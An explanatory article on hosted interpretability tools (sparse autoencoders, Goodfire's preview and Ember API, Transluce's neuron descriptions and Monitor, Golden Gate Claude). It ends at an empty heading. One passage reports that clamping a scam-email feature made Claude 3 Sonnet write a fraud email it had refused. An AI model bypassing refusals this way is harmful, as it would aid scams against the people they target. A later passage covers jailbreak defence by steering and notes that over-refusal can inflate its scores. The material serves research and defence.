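# Commercial interpretability platforms and APIs for feature-level control of AI models

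## What a feature is and what a hosted platform does with it

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and an interpretability platform makes some of its methods available online. A user submits a prompt, on a web page or through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and gets back the model's answer and a list of concepts that were active inside the model while it answered. The user can then turn one of those concepts up or down and run the prompt again. A few organisations have offered such tools since 2024. By far the best known are Goodfire, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose), and Transluce, an independent nonprofit lab that builds open tools for understanding AI systems.

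### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The model computes new activations for every piece of text, using weights that are set during training and stay the same from prompt to prompt.

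Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This makes it convenient to intervene in the model, because a vector added from outside reaches the later layers in the same form as one added by an earlier layer.

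Some of the layers, called MLP layers, consist of neurons, hidden units that each take a weighted sum of the stream and output one number. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a fifty-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a model at once and silence or stimulate any of them. However, neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often has no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds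 to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

Many researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. A direction is a particular mix of many neurons, or of many coordinates of the stream. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that a model with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Concepts stored in these directions interfere, so when one is active, others look faintly active too. A model can still work despite this interference if each concept is rare.

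*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. The network had five concepts of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were present all the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

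That is a toy model, and how far large models work the same way is still in dispute. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) called the picture "still largely an intuition" outside such models. Neurons that respond to several concepts are not proof of superposition, because Bricken and colleagues showed that training can favor them even without it. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one concept, but only ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two.

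### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions in a model's activation space, and only a few are present at any one token, it should be possible to learn a large dictionary of directions and write each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Each direction in its dictionary is called a feature and tends to represent one recognisable concept.

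The SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from one fixed point in the model, often the residual stream at a middle layer, and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and sets every negative result to zero (that is all ReLU does). The outcome $h$ has one number per feature, most of them zero, and is usually much longer than $x$. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant offset plus each active feature's direction multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

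$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i .$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The penalty grows with feature activity, and without it the SAE could rebuild $x$ from thousands of features at once, none of which need be meaningful. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, and nobody has a principled way of choosing it. Variants exist, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) still gives the same equations and loss as the standard definition.

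The method drew wide attention when Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could reflect computation that the features miss. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

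Features come out of training without names, so a second language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common, called the feature label. Goodfire used Claude to write the labels, then checked each one by testing whether a model given only the label could tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. These labels describe when a feature is active, which is not quite the same as what it does. Goodfire found that its labeling process worked poorly for many of the most influential features, because these often activate on punctuation or special tokens. Claude would then describe the punctuation and miss the information the feature stored about the surrounding text.

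### Steering, worked with two numbers

Steering means changing a model's output by changing its activations as it runs, without retraining. In a toy example, a model's residual stream holds two numbers, and an SAE has two features, one for French along the first axis and one for cookery along the second, with a decoder offset of zero. At some token the stream is $x = (3, 1)$. The encoder outputs 2.8 for French and 0.9 for cookery, so the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (2.8, 0.9)$ and the error is $(0.2, 0.1)$. Both outputs are low because the penalty pulls every activation towards zero, a known fault of the method.

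Now raise cookery from 0.9 to 4. The decoder gives $(2.8, 4)$. Putting that straight back into the model would also lower the French coordinate from 3 to 2.8, though nobody asked for less French. So the usual procedure adds the error back:

$$(2.8,\ 4) + (0.2,\ 0.1) = (3.0,\ 4.1).$$

French has returned to its original value, and cookery has changed by 3.1, the size of the edit. The remaining layers process $(3.0, 4.1)$ just as they would if the model had produced it without the edit. In a real model, the error may hold a third of the variance, so leaving it out would do far more damage. Real feature directions also overlap instead of sitting at right angles, so a push along one shifts the readings of its neighbours.

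Templeton and colleagues steered this way at every token and called it clamping. They measured the strength of a clamp in multiples of the highest activation the feature had reached in their training data. One of their features activates on errors in computer code. With correct Python code in the prompt and the feature clamped to three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. With faulty code and the feature clamped to minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The encoder can never output a negative number, but a negative clamp still works because it subtracts the feature's direction. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compares clamping with a simpler variant that adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction regardless of the feature's current value.

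Interesting results usually required setting the feature to values beyond those it reaches on ordinary text. The researchers suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features together, and they were changing only one. When they set a feature to a hundred times its maximum on ordinary text, the model typically repeated a single token endlessly.

### What the platforms sell

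Hosted platforms let users search for, inspect and steer features. A user searches by typing a word such as "sarcasm" and gets features with matching labels, so the results can be no better than the labels. A user inspects features by entering a text and seeing which ones it activates.

Inspecting which features are active can mislead, because a very active feature may have little effect on the answer. In two examples that Templeton and colleagues checked in detail, how active a feature was had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much the output changed when they removed it. Attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular output, had a correlation of about 0.81 with that change. It also takes little compute, since it needs only the gradients that deep-learning software routinely computes. Goodfire used attribution to choose which features to suggest for steering.

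Someone who already knows which property to look for can use an older tool, the probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect that property. Each new property requires its own labelled examples. An SAE is expensive to train, but it produces a whole dictionary of features, including ones nobody would have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues made a rough comparison on seven concepts where feature steering had worked. For each concept, they built an alternative steering direction from one or two examples. These directions worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. The test was small and included only cases where features had already succeeded, and the team conceded that the older methods might do as well or better with more examples.

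Steering is an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, the more familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour. Prompting changes the input text, and the model may ignore or refuse the request. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on new examples. Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights unchanged. The user sets its strength, and its effect ends when the user switches it off. Steering can also override a model's refusals. Claude 3 Sonnet declined to write an email asking someone to send money, but wrote one when Templeton and colleagues clamped a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum. Goodfire filtered out many harmful features before it opened its first demo.

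### Why anyone would host this

The most obvious reason is hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, needs 140 GB of memory for its weights alone. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) shows that this is too much for a single Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip with 80 GB. Storing the weights at 4 bits each reduces the memory needed to 35 GB, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the activations no longer quite match the ones the SAE learned from.

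This seems to have shaped what researchers studied. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores 25%, although much better models were free to download. Their remedy was a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps large models loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy. It is an academic project, so the benefits of hosting don't by themselves show that a company needs to provide it.

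A hosted platform can also spread the cost of labelling features across its customers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that automatically labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost 1,300 dollars with an open model or 8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 200,000 for earlier methods. Labels are therefore a weaker reason to pay for hosting than they used to be, though collecting the example passages still requires running a lot of text through the model, which takes substantial hardware if the model is large. A company could also keep the labels on its own servers. When Goodfire released an SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama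 3.3 as a free download, it directed people who wanted to explore the labels to its hosted service.

Commercial APIs for closed models return text and give no access to activations or gradients, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues complained. A platform for outsiders therefore has to run a model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download. In practice, that has mostly meant Meta's Llama family. Only a closed model's developer, and anyone it gives access, can steer the model by its features. Anthropic, for example, could apply an SAE to Claude 3 Sonnet because it owned the model, and it kept even the model's size out of the paper.

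## The first public steering interfaces, May to October 2024

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, a few days after it published the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered copy of the model. Users of claude.ai could click a small bridge logo beside the chat to talk to a Claude that turned nearly every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic explained in its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, that it had kept one feature turned up, with no hidden instruction to play a part and no extra training.

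The feature came from the largest of the paper's three SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. The feature was the most active one each time the team fed in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese.

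The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the paper, objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. This is a bigger problem for interpreting the feature than for steering with it, because steering can push a feature well above the highest level it reaches naturally.

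In the paper's version of the experiment, the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it is an AI and has no physical form. Anthropic reported that the steered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body.

Users of the public demo got similar answers. When they asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The programmer Simon Willison described his own tests in a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*. When he asked for pelican names, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that involved melting the chocolate in the surrounding seawater and wiping away any fog before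 pouring. A notice in the chat warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses, and Anthropic withdrew the model after 24 hours.

The experiment was decent evidence that the feature helps produce text about the bridge as well as responding to it. The researchers had named the feature based only on the text that activates it. When they steered with it on prompts where it is normally inactive, the model wrote about the bridge.

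Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) collected reactions from that week, some of which questioned how new or useful steering was. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before, and considered the work different from earlier research "in degree not kind". Stephen Casper, another researcher, complained that Anthropic had not shown SAEs beating existing tools at any practical task. One user found that the demo broke the model too much, making it misread questions as well as change the subject, and wanted a slider to set the steering strength.

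A slider might have helped less than that user hoped. In 2025 a Paris-based writer who publishes as dlouapre tried to reproduce the demo on Llama 3.1 8B, using a feature for the Eiffel Tower whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. At a steering strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and brought up the tower only at 11. Both strengths are around twice the feature's maximum, far below the ten times maximum that Anthropic used, and dlouapre could not explain how Claude had stayed coherent at that level. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured exam performance on the same Claude model and found that its accuracy also dropped sharply outside a range of −5 to 5.

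### Goodfire's research preview

On 25 September 2024, Goodfire released a research preview, a chat page for desktop computers that ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) attached. Users could chat, see which features had contributed to a reply, change their strength and get a new reply. Until then, interpretability research had mostly reached people through papers or websites for looking up features. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argued in the accompanying write-up, *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (2024), that people only really understand a technology by using it.

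The SAE worked on the residual stream at layer 19. To get training data, Goodfire ran text through Llama, saved the activations for each token and shuffled them so that tokens from the same conversation were not grouped together. The SAE used the plain ReLU design and otherwise kept Anthropic's settings. Newer designs did better on some measures, but McGrath was concerned that some of their features were active on a very large share of tokens, and investigating this would have delayed the release.

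The choice of text made a large difference. Goodfire got its best results from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Features learned from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, were interesting but did not carry over well to chat. McGrath's explanation is that many of the features that shape a reply, such as its style, are active on the special tokens that chat models use to mark where each turn begins and ends. Web pages do not contain these tokens, so an SAE trained on web pages cannot learn those features.

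Adding web text to the chat data produced a wider variety of features, many of them easy to interpret. However, far more of the features were dead or almost never active, and the team's impression was that they were much worse for steering. McGrath suspects that features become interpretable before they become steerable. The encoder determines when a feature is active, the decoder holds the direction that steering adds, and the encoder may train faster. If the text becomes more varied but there is no more of it, each feature gets fewer examples and may never become steerable. If this conjecture is right, a platform can offer an accurately labeled feature that does very little when a user turns it up.

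Claude wrote the labels from examples across the full range of each feature's activation strengths, which partly addresses the complaint about the bridge feature's name. Using a label to tell active passages from inactive ones is easy when the inactive passage is about something unrelated, so Goodfire added a harder test against the ten features with the most similar labels. The model received one label and four passages and had to pick the only passage that activated the feature, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Goodfire repeated this ten times per feature and reported that its labels could distinguish even similar features.

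### Choosing which features to offer

To choose which features to suggest, the preview's attribution method started from a token in the reply and computed

$$L_{attrib} = \pi(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}) - \bar{\pi}.$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the chosen token and $\tau_{<t}$ is all the text before it. $\pi$ is the token's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the mean logit over all possible tokens. Goodfire then took the gradient of this quantity with respect to every feature at every position. Each gradient measures how quickly the quantity would change if that feature became slightly stronger at that position.

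A toy example with only four possible tokens shows why Goodfire subtracted the mean. Feature A adds 2 to all four logits, and feature B adds 1 to the chosen token's logit and nothing to the others. A has no effect on the output, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet it adds twice as much as B to the chosen token's logit. With the mean subtracted, A scores 2 − 2 = 0 and B scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

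The more usual choice would have been the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which models are trained to maximise. But a feature can raise that probability either by promoting the token or by suppressing other tokens, and McGrath found the mixture confusing. The team also got interesting results from comparing pairs of tokens to see why the model had written one and not the other, but they left this out because it made the interface more complicated.

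The calculation gives a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each feature. Goodfire added up each column and showed users the features with the highest totals. It had also tried two other methods, taking the largest number in each column and showing the positions separately, but both were much less reliable.

Users could then set a feature anywhere between $-h_{max}$ and $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ is the largest value the feature had reached in the examples used for labelling. In Anthropic's units that is roughly −1 to 1, far below the bridge feature's 10. The narrow range was probably sensible for such a small model, given what happened to the Eiffel Tower version at a little over 2. It also suits the attribution method, which uses gradients to predict the effect of small changes and can be badly wrong about large ones.

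### How good was the dictionary?

Goodfire mainly tracked two numbers for its SAE. Average L0 is the number of features active on a typical token:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h(x_i)\|_0 ,$$

where the double bars with a subscript 0 mean "count the entries that are not zero". Researchers often assume that an SAE with a lower L0 has more interpretable features. McGrath had not found this to be particularly true, at least below 100. One problem is that L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one. A token with three strong features and forty at 0.001 has an L0 of 43, though the forty contribute almost nothing.

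The second number, fidelity, measures how much worse the model predicts text when it has to work from the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{fidelity}(x) = \frac{l_{SAE}(x) - l(x)}{l_{ablated}(x) - l(x)} .$$

$l(x)$ is the model's normal prediction loss on a text, $l_{SAE}(x)$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $l_{ablated}(x)$ is its loss when zeros replace them. Despite the metric's name, lower values are better. A perfect SAE would leave the loss unchanged and score 0, and one no better than zeros would score 1. Subtracting the value from 1 gives the share of performance that the SAE preserves.

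If the three losses were 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0 (invented figures), fidelity would be 0.2 / 10 = 0.02, meaning the SAE preserves 98%. That percentage may overstate how good the SAE is. McGrath points out that loss falls very slowly as developers use more computing power for training, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing a lot of training. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would put the model level with one trained on about a seventh of the compute.

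Goodfire added the SAE's error back in, so people using the preview did not get this weakened model. The number still matters to them because whatever the SAE fails to capture is also missing from the list of features, so they cannot search for it or steer it.

Fidelity is also slow to measure, since each text takes three runs of the model, and the result depends on how difficult the text is. As a further check, Goodfire plotted how often each feature was active. In its experience, most features in a good SAE are active on about one token in a thousand, and very rare features are often dead or work badly for steering. McGrath describes the preview's SAE as state of the art but gives no L0 or fidelity score for it, so outsiders had to judge it by trying it.

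### What went wrong when people steered

Trying out many features quickly revealed problems that these measures miss. Some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked almost identical had little or no effect. McGrath conjectures that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. If it writes part of a concept into the residual stream before layer 19 and the rest afterwards, an SAE at layer 19 can only capture the first part. Steering would change only that part, and the later layers would still add the rest unchanged.

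The SAE also contained what Goodfire called echo features, several features that seemed to activate on similar text. Training does not get rid of them because the sparsity penalty adds up the activations, so one feature at strength 1 incurs the same penalty as two at strength ½. If the penalty added up square roots instead, it would be 1 for the single feature and about 1.41 for the pair, so merging them would lower the penalty. McGrath notes that penalties of this kind would reduce the problem.

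Users could normally strengthen a behaviour by turning up one echo, but to prevent it they frequently had to set several to negative values. McGrath suggests this could be self-repair, in which the rest of the model restores a missing signal but amplifies one that has become stronger. Duplication would also explain some of the difference, since silencing one of two copies leaves the other in place. The difference is inconvenient for safety, where people usually want steering to stop a model from doing something.

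In December 2024, Goodfire followed the preview with Ember, a developer API that also supported the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

### Transluce describes every neuron

Transluce launched on 23 October 2024, a month after Goodfire's preview. In their launch letter, its founders argued that companies building AI cannot be the main judges of its safety, because their commercial interests conflict with that role. The founders wanted tools that outsiders could check and use, and promised to release their own as open source.

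Their first tools did not use SAEs. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced written descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Each neuron needed two descriptions, because its value can be positive or negative, and the two can mean different things. One neuron reaches its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

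For each neuron, the team searched chat and web text for the passages that activated it most. They highlighted the most active tokens in 10 to 20 of these passages and asked a language model, the explainer, what the passages had in common. A single answer was often poor, so they asked many times and kept the best. For one neuron in the last layer, the guess "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and the guess that the neuron responds to fragments of words such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

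To produce these scores, another model, the simulator, received a description and a passage and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, so a perfect description would get 1. Choi and colleagues computed it on 25 new passages for each neuron: the 20 that activated it most and 5 chosen at random. The random passages lower the scores of descriptions so broad that they would fit almost any text.

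The descriptions in the released database came from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The team first had it write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. The fine-tuned version wrote 25 descriptions for every neuron in Llama, and the highest-scoring description of each neuron went into the database. The team then used 8,000 neurons from that database to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama to write descriptions, and it did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini. They still used GPT-4o-mini for the database because they were short of the hardware to run Llama at that scale. Transluce co-founder Steinhardt, in his December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, described the pipeline as consisting of open 8-billion-parameter models, which is true of the simulator and the fine-tuned Llama explainer but not of the GPT-4o-mini model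 that wrote the database's descriptions.

The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three quarters of this paid for GPT-4o-mini and the rest for running the simulator.

To compare the automatic descriptions with human ones, the team had four people each describe several neurons and picked the person with the best scores, who was a co-author of the paper. That person then described 100 random neurons in six hours and could test each description on the simulator and improve it. The human descriptions scored 0.55 on average and the automatic ones 0.61, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

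The comparison was uneven because the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the annotator averaged three. The simulator had also been trained on automatic descriptions, so its scores may have been biased towards their style. To check this, Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The gap shrank to 0.38 against 0.34, and the automatic descriptions still scored higher for 65 neurons. They seem about as good as descriptions written quickly by a careful person.

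The descriptions are still some way from accurate. A correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in activation unexplained, and most of the test passages were those that activated the neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions do not cover how a neuron behaves at lower levels of activation.

### Monitor and the two decimals

Transluce built the descriptions into Monitor, which it called an observability interface. A user chatted with Llama, and Monitor listed the neurons involved in the reply, ranked by activation or by attribution. There were usually too many to read, so an AI assistant called the linter grouped those with related descriptions. The user could steer Llama by naming a concept in plain language. Monitor found the neurons with matching descriptions and strengthened or suppressed them together.

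Editing whole groups was a sensible response to the kind of trouble Goodfire had with suppression, because it did not depend on finding the one right unit. But Monitor was limited by its neuron descriptions, which came from passages where the neurons were very active. The neurons with the highest attribution were sometimes only moderately active, so a user could find the right neuron and read the wrong explanation of it. The linter also sometimes found no informative groups.

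Transluce's main example was the well-known mistake, often made by language models, of saying that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Steinhardt presented it as one of the puzzles that Monitor had helped to explain. According to Choi and colleagues, experiments with Monitor revealed "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. This suggests an explanation for the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. A model that partly treats the numbers as verses or dates will put them in the wrong order, even if it can do the arithmetic. The fix was to suppress the irrelevant neurons and ask again.

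A reader commenting on Transluce's launch letter described using the same procedure on a different mistake. Llama had answered that there were no Rs in "berry", and Monitor showed groups of neurons for currencies and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is the usual abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered that there were two. The reader had been trying for some time to fix letter-counting errors with SAEs before succeeding in Monitor.

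These explanations are persuasive partly because they are easy to understand, which is a reason to be careful with them. A question with two possible answers can flip from wrong to right after almost any disturbance to the model. A stronger test would use many pairs of numbers and suppress an equal number of random neurons for comparison. If the Bible explanation is right, suppressing those neurons should help the model compare 9.8 and 9.11, where verse order and numerical order disagree, but make little difference with 9.3 and 9.8, where they agree.

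### Why start from neurons?

Transluce chose to work with neurons, although most interpretability researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons are hard to interpret. The practical reason was that neurons are already in the model, while an SAE takes a lot of computing power to train, and Choi and colleagues found good descriptions of neurons useful without one. Neurons also introduce no reconstruction error, because a list of all the MLP neurons includes everything those layers compute, while an SAE's dictionary always leaves something out.

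Choi and colleagues also argued that if a model stores several concepts in the same neurons, one concept may set off neurons that belong to another, and this could cause some of the model's mistakes. The "bible" neurons might be an example. Someone investigating why a model confuses two things may therefore want to look at the neurons where the two overlap. An SAE tries to separate the concepts, which could hide this overlap.

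Suppressing a neuron, however, suppresses everything it does. If a "bible" neuron also helps with something unrelated, turning it off to fix a sum could damage that too, and the user could not tell this from a one-line description. Transluce's method can describe SAE features just as well as neurons. Choi and colleagues left the question of which are better for which tasks to future work, and researchers took it up again in 2026.

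## Goodfire's Ember API, December 2024

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire released Ember, an API that let developers use the controls from the September preview's chat page in their own programs. It ran two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much stronger Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, Ember used one SAE, which Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of 32 in the smaller model and layer 50 of 80 in the larger one, a little past the middle of each.

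Goodfire wanted developers to program with features. A month earlier, its chief executive had argued in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (Ho, 2024) that developers could not build safe and reliable systems with black-box techniques alone. He called the alternative "neuron programming", although developers would be programming SAE features rather than neurons.

### Variants and edits

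A developer began by creating a variant, which was a base model plus a list of edits to its features, without copying any weights. In Goodfire's client code from November 2024, a saved variant contains the base model's name and an entry for each edited feature, with its label, its number in the SAE, its highest recorded activation, and the kind and size of the edit. Even for the 70B model, a variant was a few lines of text that a developer could store, send to a colleague or reload.

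The API offered two kinds of edit. A nudge added a fixed amount to the feature's existing value, and a pin held the feature at one value, as Anthropic's clamping did. Typical values were between −1 and 1, according to Goodfire's reference pages. The unit is probably the feature's highest recorded activation, as in the preview, which would explain why the saved file includes that number. For developers who only want to switch a feature on or off, the November code sets "on" to 0.5 and "off" to −0.3, so "off" pushes the model away from the concept as well as silencing the feature.

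### Finding the right feature

Even for an 8B model, the features in Goodfire's beta guide are numbered as high as 65,042. A list that long is impractical to read through, so Goodfire's *Quickstart* offers developers three ways to search it.

Auto Steer was the easiest method. The developer described the wanted behaviour in a sentence, and Ember chose the features and their values. Goodfire built it because finding the right features and setting their strength correctly is difficult in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

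Developers who wanted to choose features themselves could search the labels. Goodfire's November 2024 beta guide shows a search for pirates that returned five results. Three were about pirates, one was "Mischievous behavior and troublemaking", and one was about mentions of rum. Search ranked labels by how close their meaning was to the query, so it returned results even when the dictionary had no feature for the concept. Another function, described in Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, listed a feature's nearest neighbours, which gave developers a second way to judge what the feature represented.

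In the remaining method, contrastive search, the developer supplied two sets of conversations, one showing behaviour to avoid and one showing behaviour to encourage, and Ember returned the features that differed between them. This comparison alone produced many irrelevant features, so Goodfire added a step that reordered the results by how well each feature's label fitted a short description of the goal.

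An example in the beta guide shows why that step helped. It compares a conversation containing an ordinary offer of assistance with one containing a joke about an alligator. The top two results were about telling jokes, as intended, but the third was "The user's turn to speak in a conversation", probably because the example mistakenly attributes the joke to the user instead of the assistant. Contrastive search picks up any difference between the two sets, including ones the developer has not noticed.

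### One request from call to reply

The beta guide, which used the older Llama 3 8B, includes the outputs of its example requests. In one example, the developer takes the first feature in the search results, "Pirate-related language and themes", nudges it by 0.8, and sends the message "Hello. How are you?"

The client library sends Goodfire's server the message, the name of the base model and the list of edits. The request uses the same format as OpenAI's API, which many programs already supported. A developer could keep using OpenAI's library by changing the address and the key and adding a "controller" field for the edits.

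Ember applies the edit on the server, at the SAE's layer, while the model generates its reply token by token. The model stops when the reply is complete or reaches a limit, which was 2,048 tokens by default. The default settings also fixed the random seed, so sending the same request twice should give the same reply.

The reply in the guide opens with a greeting in a "pirate voice" and continues, "I'm a pirate-themed pirate, but I donated me ship". The edit clearly worked, though at 0.8 the small model's output was already losing coherence.

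Turning a behaviour down gave a more ambiguous result. In the guide, Goodfire nudges three joke-related features to −0.4 and prompts the model for a joke. The model still replies that it would be delighted to tell one, then gives a question about how to make a wish come true, answered with magic dust and good fortune. Goodfire fairly presented this as a model with no sense of humour. However, the change would not have worked for a developer who wanted the model to stop telling jokes, because it still told a bad one.

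### Reading features and acting on them

Developers could also use Ember without steering, by submitting a conversation and getting back its most active features, either for the whole text or for a single token. By default, Ember ranked features by the number of tokens on which they were active, but developers could choose the mean, maximum or sum instead. They could export the full table of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each feature, to use in their own software. For a 500-token conversation and a dictionary of 65,000 features, that table has more than 32 million entries, nearly all of them zero.

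These readings were a useful check on the labels. In one beta guide example, Goodfire searched for features about "animals such as whales" and measured the activations of the five results on a short exchange that called whales cetaceans. "Whales and their characteristics" averaged about 2.5 and a wildlife feature 0.6. The other three, including "Animal characteristics and behaviors, especially mammals", measured zero, so a whale detector built from the labels alone would have included three features that were inactive on this exchange.

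Conditions let developers make steering depend on feature activations. The developer chose a feature and a threshold, and Ember acted when the feature's activation passed that threshold. In Goodfire's standard example, the model starts to talk like a pirate only when a whale feature rises above 0.75. Developers could combine conditions with "and" or "or", compare two features, or describe a condition in words and have Ember build it. Besides changing features, a condition could run the developer's own function or stop the reply. This part of the product was new, and a month before launch Goodfire's code still carried a warning that programmable variants were experimental and might change.

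Stopping a reply was useful because the developer's program could catch the interruption and do something else. In 2025, Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, described several of Goodfire's example programs. One stopped the model when a feature for the Coca-Cola brand became active, added information about a brand partnership to the instructions, and let the model continue from where it had stopped. Another watched for requests for computer code and switched to a longer set of instructions when it found one. With both programs, developers paid for the extra text only on requests that needed it.

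A developer could have done much the same with a keyword filter or a second, cheaper model. A feature might catch a topic that the text never names, but only if the developer chooses the right feature and a suitable threshold. The thresholds in Goodfire's examples run from 0.3 to 0.8, and its guide advises developers to test their conditions thoroughly. Goodfire's example of stopping a reply waits for the full text before showing any of it. If a program instead displays each token as it arrives, the user may read part of an unwanted answer before the condition stops it.

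Goodfire's most ambitious use of conditions was against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. It built a model variant that detected signs of a jailbreak and then strengthened a refusal feature. Using prompts from a public test set, the company reported that this made the model drastically more resistant, with no effect on performance, speed or cost. A model that refuses everything would also resist every jailbreak, so this result is only as informative as the accompanying test on harmless requests.

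### A pirate on the Andromeda Galaxy

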